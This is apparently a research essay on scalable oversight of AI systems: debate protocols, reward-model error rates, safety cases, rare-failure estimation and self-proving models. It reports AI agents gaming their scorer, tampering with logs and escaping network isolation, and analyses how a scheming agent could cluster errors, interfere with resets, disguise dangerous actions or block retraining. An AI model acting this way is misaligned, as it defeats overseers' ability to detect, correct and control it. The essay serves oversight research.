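"Merely unexamined" is too generous a description. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, says that the agents tried to trick the program that scored their work and to tamper with logs. Such concealment makes an act harder to find, but the act can still be easy to judge once someone finds it. The outside evidence is limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked at OpenAI for a total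 of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to consider only the events of 7–13 July.

On this evidence, the main difficulty was finding the acts and responding to them. As with problems in NP, checking the evidence was easier than finding it. A debate critic could help by pointing to the relevant action in a long record, and so could a reward model that needed little enough compute to run on every action instead of a sample. Neither would require an efficient solution to the hardest problems in PSPACE.

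One incident cannot show how often harmful acts are easy to recognise. People are also more likely to discover obvious harmful acts, so known incidents tend to make harm look easier to judge than it is. A subtle flaw in a safety assessment, for example, might never be noticed.

### Questions that are hard for the attacker too

Another reply to the critics is that a question hard for everyone is also hard for the AI system that would exploit it. Suppose the system proposes ten designs for a drug, one of which has a dangerous side effect that nobody can predict. The system cannot choose the dangerous design on purpose, because it cannot predict the effect either. It may still choose that design by accident and cause harm, but the chance of choosing it would be only one in ten.

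Barnes and Christiano rely on a similar idea when they explain what they want from debate. They are concerned with harm from misalignment rather than incompetence, and they assume that in such cases the model knows both the consequences of a dangerous action and that people would object to them. An overseer who learned everything the model knew could then foresee the harm too, without having to solve problems that are beyond the model.

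This reply rules out many of the inputs in the worst-case bound as deliberate threats, with two important exceptions. One is that the policy may have information that the overseer lacks. If it multiplies two large primes and reveals only the product, a question about the factors is easy for the policy and hard for everyone else. Developers could reject any output that depends on a claim the policy will not explain, but this would also reject some useful outputs.

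Obfuscated arguments are the other exception. The policy can detect that its conclusion is false but cannot locate the flaw, so eliciting all its information about the individual steps would not expose the mistake. The policy would have to report that the conclusion itself is false, and training it to win debates gives it no incentive to do so.

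## How rare a wrong verdict has to be

Suppose a reward model checks a million decisions a day and is wrong about 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 a day. If each wrong verdict costs ten dollars, the loss is $1,000 a day, which a large company could accept. But if one wrong verdict in a thousand causes a catastrophe, the company should expect a catastrophe every ten days. To keep the chance of one below 1% a year, it would need fewer than about one catastrophic error in 36 billion decisions.

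Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm one error can do and how soon developers can correct the system. People who stress how easy typical questions are and people who worry about the rare hard ones can therefore agree on the rate and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

### Low-stakes settings

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

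Formally, let *d* be the most a single decision can change the total value, assuming the system acts well from then on. Let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The setting is low-stakes if *dk* is small compared with everything at stake.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, quote the bound that goes with this definition. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with a system that acts as its developers intend, could be kept to

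O(*dk*√*T*),

where O means "up to a constant factor". Take that factor to be 1, and suppose that *d* is $10 and *k* is 100. After a million decisions the bound is $1 million, or $1 per decision. After 100 million it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The bound is uninformative until *T* exceeds *k*², because before then it is larger than *dT*, the loss if every decision went as badly as possible.

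The argument for the bound does not require developers to anticipate difficult questions. When the questions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining adapts it to the new ones, and no decision in the meantime causes a loss greater than *d*. Theorists have proved the √*T* growth for convex training objectives, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but neural networks' objectives are not convex. Christiano still expects something similar to hold for neural networks, partly because a weakness in the training algorithm would limit the well-behaved system as well as the real one.

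A reward model is an imperfect objective. If it is wrong about a share ε of the policy's decisions, those errors can cost up to a further ε*d* per decision, and retraining on the same wrong verdicts will not remove the loss. In the opening example, that limit is a tenth of a cent per decision, or the same $1,000 a day. A low-stakes setting can therefore tolerate hard cases, provided they stay rare among the outputs the policy currently produces.

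Small errors can still add up if they all push in the same direction. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin that world if people did not understand the steps.

### A safety case that tolerates errors

A safety case argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers send a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate beforehand and keep training it while it is in use.

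The argument has four claims:

| Claim | What it depends on | If one error can be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | Debaters do not avoid strategies that would earn them high rewards | Still needed |
| Debaters who play this well are wrong in only a small share of cases | Obfuscated arguments do not win, human judgements are mostly right, and small errors in probabilities do not change the conclusion | Still needed, but a small share may be too many |
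| The error rate stays below ε while the agent is in use | Developers keep retraining the agent on debates about its latest actions | Fails, because the damage can come before the retraining |
| An error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm | Serious harm takes many bad actions, and the agent cannot take that many in one run | Fails by definition |

Debate only has to keep the average error rate low. The safety of the arrangement then depends on the last row's claim about the datacentre and the agent's opportunities to do harm.

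UK AISI, the government institute where Buhl and colleagues work, explains in a forum version of the paper how developers might defend that claim. Because developers cannot tell which errors the debates will miss or what harm those errors will cause, they would treat every error as if a perfectly competent schemer (an AI system that hides harmful aims) had chosen it. They would then estimate *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could produce an unacceptable outcome, such as a false paper that passes every check.

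The value of *Z* makes an enormous difference. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad:

| Bad actions needed (*Z*) | Chance that a run contains enough of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |

Developers have to estimate *Z* by imagining possible attacks, and further training could lower *Z* by making the agent more capable. The estimate also assumes that the datacentre is secure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet, so developers would need good evidence for that assumption.

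The other claims have gaps too. Nobody knows how to guarantee that debaters aren't holding back good strategies. The sketch relies on a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments. It offers no evidence yet that conclusions would hold despite small errors in probabilities. UK AISI accepts that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

### Proposals for high-stakes settings

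A setting is high-stakes if a few wrong decisions can do unacceptable damage. UK AISI expects the most dangerous superhuman systems to operate in such settings. It hopes that earlier systems, if carefully contained, could do useful safety research in low-stakes settings. UK AISI has two ideas for extending the safety case.

The first is to train on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. Developers could then keep the error rate among candidates at ε without waiting for real damage, and reduce the expected loss further by generating many candidates. This would help keep the error rate stable but would only partly solve the problem of a single catastrophic error. However, the error rate can rise if the system takes the candidate that the reward model scores highest, as in best-of-*n* sampling.

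The second idea is to reuse evidence from the low-stakes case. A method for finding situations where a model would behave badly, developed to check that debaters are not holding back, could also supply training data that resemble real use. UK AISI adds that proving a low error rate should increase confidence that the system is close to fully aligned. It suggests that human judges may make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, which would leave mostly harmless errors. Critics of efficient reward models instead expect the remaining errors to be concentrated in harmful cases. UK AISI offers no evidence for its suggestion and says it is far from confident in either idea.

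### What a clean test can establish

Developers who need a very low error rate also have to show that they have achieved it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. After *N* tests without a failure, developers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*N*. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*N*.

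| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors per day at that limit, with a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001, or one every 1,000 days |

If a debate cost one cent, the debates in the last row would cost $30 million. The result would also hold only for the distribution that the developers tested, and further training of the policy would change that distribution. A thousand rewordings of one question would not count as a thousand independent tests.

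### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When failures are much rarer than one in *N*, a sample of *N* almost always contains none, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods that might tell such rates apart. They gave random text to small language models with one, two or four layers. A "failure" occurred when the model output one particular token next, which had a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

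The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose 1 in a million ordinary inputs causes a failure, and a new distribution makes those inputs 10,000 times as common. A sample of 1,000 should contain about ten failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 10/10,000 divided by 1,000, or 1 in a million.

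Importance sampling works only if it can find failures, and finding them may be computationally hard. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random. Developers might likewise be able to estimate how often a reward model errs without finding any errors. Wu and Hilton tried methods of this kind, which extrapolate from a model's internal activations. These methods did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

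In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and data and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest failures as zero because it found no examples. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that approaches a rare failure in stages, so that a probability of 1 in a million might become six successive steps of 1 in 10. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method tended to give estimates that were too high. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth overall but varied more from token to token. It generally scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older method scored better when underestimates counted for much more, as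 they might for a developer trying to rule out a catastrophe.

These experiments concerned single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from five language models. The researchers altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

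Their results also show how much a small test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

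Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed this variation between requests. They measured how likely each request in a small test was to produce a harmful answer, then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a larger set. They assumed that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000.

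When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% of forecasts were too low. They tested forecasts for sets up to a thousand times as large as the original and always drew both sets from the same distribution. An adversary who adapted to the model, or a policy in training, would break that condition.

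All these methods need an automatic way to recognise a failure, such as a particular token, a keyword or a model that judges harm. A reward model fails when its verdict is wrong, and developers would have to run a debate on each sampled output to check the verdict. Importance sampling would reduce the number of debates, but the estimate would still miss any errors that debate shares with the reward model.

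### Concentrating oversight where errors cost most

If developers cannot make errors rare everywhere, they can try to make them rarest where they would do the most damage. Nayebi (2026) supports this approach with a theoretical argument in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In his model, people and AI systems start with different beliefs about the state of the world. They exchange messages until they expect roughly the same score on each objective. Agents with limited computing power learn about one another's beliefs by sampling.

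Nayebi proves that if two agents' initial beliefs differ by an amount ν, they may need around 1/ν samples before they can start the exchange. A sample much smaller than that will probably miss the state they disagree about, for a reason similar to the one behind the 3/*N* rule. In the case he constructs, ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, *D*, so the agents need around *e*ᴰ samples. With 50 states, they need about 5 × 10²¹.

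He concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what its overseers want, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, so oversight should focus on the parts that matter most for safety. The proof shows that overseers can miss extremely rare states, but it doesn't show that a policy will find them, so it doesn't establish inevitability. A policy that explores at random would almost never reach them either.

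The advice about oversight does not depend on that claim. Suppose developers can run 3,000 debates a day, and 1,000 of the system's million daily decisions could cause serious harm. If they choose decisions at random, they will check about three of the dangerous ones. They could instead check all 1,000 and use the other 2,000 debates on a random sample of the rest. If that sample contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for ordinary decisions would be 0.15%, compared with 0.1% for an error-free random sample of 3,000.

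This works only if developers can recognise which decisions could cause serious harm, which is often easier than judging whether a decision is right. For instance, a simple rule can flag every command that deletes data, even if deciding whether the deletion is justified takes a long debate. But a policy that learned which decisions receive less scrutiny could disguise a dangerous one as routine.

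### Errors saved for the decisions that count

An average error rate is much less reassuring if a system can control when it makes errors. A reward model has no such control, but a policy that has found its errors can exploit them selectively.

At an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 runs of the research agent, with 1,000 actions each, would contain about 1,000 bad actions. If these were spread randomly across the runs, almost certainly no run would contain ten. But an agent that concentrated them could put ten in each of 100 runs. The average error rate would be the same, but 10% of the runs would contain enough bad actions to cause unacceptable harm.

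UK AISI recognises this danger. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from continuing a plan from one run to the next. But the agent might interfere with the reset, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Resets also don't stop an agent from grouping its errors within a single run.

Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting gives more protection than the average does, because *dk* is the damage if every decision before retraining goes wrong. If developers retrain the system in the opening example once a day, and no decision can cost more than ten dollars, the company can lose at most $10 million a day. A company that plans for that loss rather than the expected $1,000 does not have to assume that errors are spread out. But retraining will correct the system only if later verdicts are right about what went wrong, so a company whose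 debates keep ending in approval of the same errors could lose money again the next day.

The definition no longer applies if a few decisions can prevent the retraining. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to employees. He said a serious failure might look less like employees embezzling a little money than like employees seizing what their employer would need to give the work to someone else. Decisions about access to training data, model weights and monitoring therefore need separate protection and verdicts that developers can rely on every time, however good the average verdict is elsewhere.

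## Debate protocols that are right on average and on every question

A company deciding whether to give an AI system access to the system's own training data could know that debate is right on 95% of questions and still not know whether it is right on this one. Theorists divide a debate protocol's guarantee into completeness, which means that an honest debater can win when the claim is true, and soundness, which means that a dishonest debater loses when the claim is false. Each can hold on every question, or only on most questions from some distribution.

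The original debate theorem covers every question in PSPACE but assumes perfect debaters. In 2023, researchers proved a guarantee for debaters with limited computing power, covering every question in a narrow class of problems. In 2025, they proposed a protocol with a guarantee that holds on average for a broader class, and in October 2026 they obtained a guarantee for every question in that class.

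### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this protocol, an honest debater needs only polynomial time and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes down every step of her argument. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks it. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. Bob can find any flaw by going through the steps in order, because Alice has not left out any steps.

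People do not always agree, so another version of the protocol has Alice estimate what share of people would accept each step. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning, and excludes one because she thinks three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

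The sample size grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the result depends on individual judgements. If no judgement's probability changes by more than *x*, the probability of the final result changes by less than *Kx*. The constants are so large that even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

The main restriction is that people must be able to check the complete argument, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a powerful AI system could do a polynomial-time computation that is too long to write out for people to check. Debates that split a claim into subclaims avoid writing everything out, but they allow obfuscated arguments, in which Bob knows that a conclusion is false but cannot find the false step.

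### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the corrected version of a 2025 paper, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
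2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination with Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
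5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth, and the debate continues with that subclaim. After *d* levels, a person's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice again argues that the product of two large primes is prime, by claiming that each of four ranges contains no factor. Bob knows that her conclusion is false but not which range holds the smaller factor, so he says that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every combination drawn in step 4 then contains one false claim, which agrees with his estimate that the number is not prime, so Alice gains nothing.

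Alice can still pick a range and bet that Bob's estimate of 75% for that claim is too low. If she does not know where the factor is either, she is right three times in four. She gains 0.25 when she is right and loses 0.75 when she is wrong, so on average she breaks even.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that produces probabilities she cannot distinguish from the truth on average. Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice if *q* is small, but with 60 subclaims he would have to consider 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸.

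The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities, and each correction requires the true answers. Nobody could carry out this procedure on questions whose answers are unknown. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but developers would have to rely on training to find him.

### Stable arguments

Honest provers also need protection, because Bob could assign probabilities that are too low to true subclaims. Suppose a true conclusion depends on all 60 of Alice's subclaims. Bob could say that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and give each a 1/60 chance of being false. His estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by less than 2 percentage points, so Alice can win very little by challenging any of them.

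Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. In the worst case, errors always come in groups of exactly ten. If this happens 40% of the time, to ten of the 40 chosen at random, each study has a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion has a 40% chance, so ρ = 4.

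Stability limits how well Bob can hide a wrong estimate. If his estimate for a claim is off by some amount and his estimates for the subclaims are consistent with it, at least one subclaim estimate must be off by at least 1/ρ times that amount. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level to compensate, so Bob gains nothing by spreading his error over many subclaims.

The July 2026 correction changed this definition. The 2025 version used conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is wrong given the results for others, which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition limits only each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong, so it also covers errors that occur together. Whether errors occur together can make a large difference. If the 40 studies each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, they would lose their majority 0.5% of the time, compared with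 40% when errors come in groups of ten.

### Right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions

If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however Bob plays. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, a suitable Bob can hold her average to 0.8/ρ^(*d*+1) plus a small error term, so she does better by answering accurately.

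Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this difference to prove that, at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε = 1%. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about Alice. She must be able to solve every subclaim, and her arguments must be stable, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, each condition can fail on only about 1 question in 410,000. Weaker assumptions might be enough in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

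The guarantee also holds only on average. Rewards depend on random draws, so the result of a single debate does not show whether the answer was right, and the theorem does not identify which questions Alice gets wrong. Training has to follow the order of moves in the equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a strong response to her current strategy.

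An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, even if she knows all the answers. But soundness does not depend on stability, so she cannot gain on average by using unstable arguments for false claims. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that this kind of average guarantee was necessary, and left a proof as an open problem.

### Objecting to fragile arguments

Four of the same researchers then found a protocol that works on every question in the same class. In it, described by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob does not estimate any probabilities:

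1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. Her answers must imply her conclusion.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with it.
4. After *d* levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

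Bob more often picks the subclaims that matter most to the conclusion. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Of the weightings that meet this condition, he uses the one with the smallest total. That total is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals its stability measure ρ when Alice's answers are right.

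If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers must together be enough to change it, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one, even though he doesn't know which ones are false.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it. If Alice says two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a paper she is lying about. The table shows how this changes for a field with 60 papers.

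| Alice's argument | Errors needed to change the conclusion | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and all 60 papers agree | 30 | 2 | At least 50% | 32 |
| A majority is enough, and 40 agree | 10 | 4 | At least 25% | 1,024 |
| A majority is enough, and 31 agree | 1 | 31 | At least 3% | 29 million |
| All 60 must agree, and they do | 1 | 60 | At least 2% | 778 million |

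If the limit is 4, Alice loses immediately with either of the last two arguments. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when people's judgements are imprecise, because a conclusion that one slightly doubtful paper could overturn deserves suspicion.

At each level, Bob again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer, so he catches a false claim in a debate of *d* levels with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, and Bob would need about 4,700 debates to catch the false claim with 99% probability. In general, for a question of length *n*, running on the order of ρ*ᵈ* log *n* debates makes the chance of missing it negligible. Checking every subclaim in a five-level argument with 60 subclaims at each split would take 778 million judgements.

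Honesty is also a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best response depends on Alice's strategy.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it has access only to human judgements and not to how people reach them. To be right 90% of the time, Bob and the judge need at least 0.8ρ*ᵈ* judgements between them, or 820 with ρ = 4 and *d* = 5. This holds for every argument whose final subclaims are all different, even if the judge can see the whole tree. The total includes Bob's predictions of what a person would say, so the person does not have to make all 820 judgements. Bob could check most of the final subclaims himself and refer only one that he expects Alice to lose.

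### Which questions "every question" includes

The guarantee covers every question for which Alice can find an argument that is stable at every level and whose subclaims she can solve. If a claim is true but all her arguments for it are fragile, she loses or has to give the wrong answer. Mathematical proofs, for example, are fragile because one wrong step invalidates the whole thing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs of mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

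This also rules out many of the questions that made debate attractive to theorists. In the debate about counting primes, Alice's total is wrong if her count for either half of the range is wrong, so ρ is 2. If Bob cannot count the primes himself, he has to guess which half to dispute. Over 200 levels of halving, his chance of catching a lie could be as low as 1 in 2²⁰⁰.

These limits help a developer who wants to copy the verdicts. The debaters run in polynomial time, and ρ*ᵈ* stays polynomial if *d* grows no faster than log *n*. If a polynomial-size circuit can also predict the human judgements, the worst-case bound for PSPACE does not prevent an exact copy, though a copy that reran the debates would save no computation.

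Some stable arguments may not need an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single AI system when the result does not change if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. According to Li and colleagues, this method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas theirs lets Alice divide up the claim as the debate proceeds.

Both debate theorems treat the final human judgements as correct by definition. If people misjudged 0.1% of the final subclaims, an honest Alice would lose about 1 debate in 1,000. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, a dishonest Alice might lose about as often, so repeating the debate would not tell them apart. The per-question guarantee at this depth therefore requires an error rate well below 0.1%, whether the judge is a person or a reward model trained to imitate one. Irving's protocol for human errors addresses a related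 problem, but nobody has combined it with this protocol.

### What a trained copy inherits

A reward model may lose the per-question guarantee even when the protocol provides it, partly because one debate is not enough to label a claim. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, an honest Alice always wins, but a dishonest one may win 1,023 debates out of 1,024. A reward model trained on one debate per claim might therefore learn to score true claims at 100% and false ones at 99.9%. Rejecting 99% of false claims could take 4,700 debates per claim.

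Even perfect labels cover only the training examples, so the reward model has to generalise from these to new questions and answers. A low error rate on a test set does not guarantee that a particular output is correct.

Mistakes in the verdicts can also do more damage than ordinary labelling mistakes. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that have to learn the judge's rule from its verdicts. In each round, the debaters receive a question, propose an answer, debate it and see who won, but they never learn the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, *d* (not the number of levels above), as the smallest upper limit on mistakes that any deterministic strategy can guarantee when the judge makes no errors.

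Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in *k* rounds. For every *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct a learning problem of dimension *d* in which any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *dk*. They also describe a randomised strategy that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average for any problem of dimension *d*, provided the debaters cooperate.

In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every prediction, *k* wrong labels cause about *k* mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. If the hidden constants are 1 and the dimension is 10, then 1,000 wrong labels in 100,000 rounds would cause about 1,100 mistakes. In the worst debate problems, the same number of wrong verdicts could cause about 10,000.

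One example shows why verdicts are less informative than labels. The correct answer is the same for every question, either always yes or always no. Each debater has two possible arguments, so there are four possible exchanges. On every question, one of these exchanges leads the judge to the wrong answer, and the debaters don't know which. When the judge otherwise follows its rule, the debaters make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many questions they debate. But if a third of the verdicts are corrupted in the worst way, every strategy is wrong on at least half the questions on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. If a learner had ordinary labels instead, and two-thirds of them were right, it could find the answer by taking the majority.

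In Lechner and colleagues' work, the learners are the debaters, so the result does not directly measure the errors of a separate reward model. A reward model trained on labels that are nearly always right is closer to the ordinary case. The result gives developers a reason to pay for repeated debates, because repetition makes the verdicts more like ordinary labels.

The debaters' win rates can also be misleading. In another example, the Proposer keeps using any answer and argument that have not yet lost, and the Responder never raises the objection that would expose a wrong answer. Under the usual objective, every Responder strategy counts as optimal, because in the worst case the Responder loses every debate whatever it does. The Proposer loses at most 1.5 debates on average but is wrong on at least a quarter of the questions. If training instead penalises the Responder only for losses it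 could have avoided, the average number of wrong answers falls to 1.5 or less. A developer who saw only that the Proposer won nearly every debate could not tell which of these two error rates it had.

### Models that prove their own answers

Another approach is to accept a model that is right only on average but require it to prove each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such systems self-proving models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model gives an answer and then has to convince a fixed verification algorithm, *V*, by responding to its questions.

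The two parts of the guarantee differ in scope. For a random input, the model gives a correct answer and convinces *V* with high probability. For every input, no model can convince *V* of a wrong answer, except with some small probability. Course slides from MIT write this condition as

Pr[*V* accepts a wrong answer] ≤ δ for every input and every dishonest prover.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer correct. Such proofs can be short. To verify that the greatest common divisor of 221 and 143 is 13, anyone can check that 13 divides both numbers and that 2 × 221 − 3 × 143 = 13. Any common divisor of 221 and 143 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 13 and cannot be larger.

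If the model gives a wrong answer, *V* almost certainly rejects it, so the user knows not to rely on it. The model and *V* together therefore behave almost like an errorless heuristic, which returns either a correct answer or "don't know". Training affects how often the user gets an answer, but the protection against wrong answers holds even if the model is badly trained or dishonest.

A suitable *V* is hard to find. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that self-proving models depend on hand-designed verifiers. People can write one for greatest common divisors, which have a precise definition, but nobody can write an algorithm that decides whether a contract is fair or a safety assessment is convincing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification only for training or assumes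 that the checker makes no mistakes.

The protocol of Li and colleagues could replace *V* for claims that depend on human judgement. The policy would act as Alice and defend its answer in repeated debates. A false answer would very likely lose, but true answers with fragile arguments would lose too. The judge would also have to be accurate enough for the depth of the debate.

### Declining to answer and debating selected cases

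A reward model can also decline to score an output when its confidence is low. This requires much less computation than a debate, but it helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. During the ring attack, KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, so a confidence threshold would not have caught most of those errors. A self-proving model's refusals are more reliable because they depend on *V*, not on the model's confidence.

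Developers also have to decide how to reward outputs that receive no score. If those outputs get no reward, the policy has an incentive to avoid hard questions, including ones it could have answered well. Sending the unscored outputs to a debate would avoid this but take more computation. In the earlier example, a debate took 100 times as much computation as a score from the reward model, so debating 1% of outputs would double the total computation, compared with a hundredfold increase for debating all of them.

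A strong guarantee on an individual question takes far more resources. If it requires 4,700 such debates, one question uses as many resources as 470,000 scores, and doubling the budget would cover only about two questions in a million. Developers could reserve this treatment for the few decisions that need a reliable verdict every time. Prover-estimator debate would not be suitable for those decisions, because its guarantee concerns average behaviour.

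Using the reward model only as a filter would greatly reduce the number of debates needed. Suppose the policy writes 100 answers and the reward model scores them. Developers could debate the highest-scoring answer first and move on to the next only if it lost. The reward model might still discard good answers or rank bad ones first, but no answer would be used unless it won a debate. This has the same structure as a self-proving model, since the reward model's errors affect how often the system produces a usable answer, while the debate protects against false ones.

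For systems already in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a check that needs no human judge in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate. Alice and Bob would continue to debate each answer, and users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected. This checks every answer, but its reliability depends on Bob's ability to spot flaws that Alice missed. Developers could test that ability by having other models or people closely examine a random sample of the answers Bob accepted.
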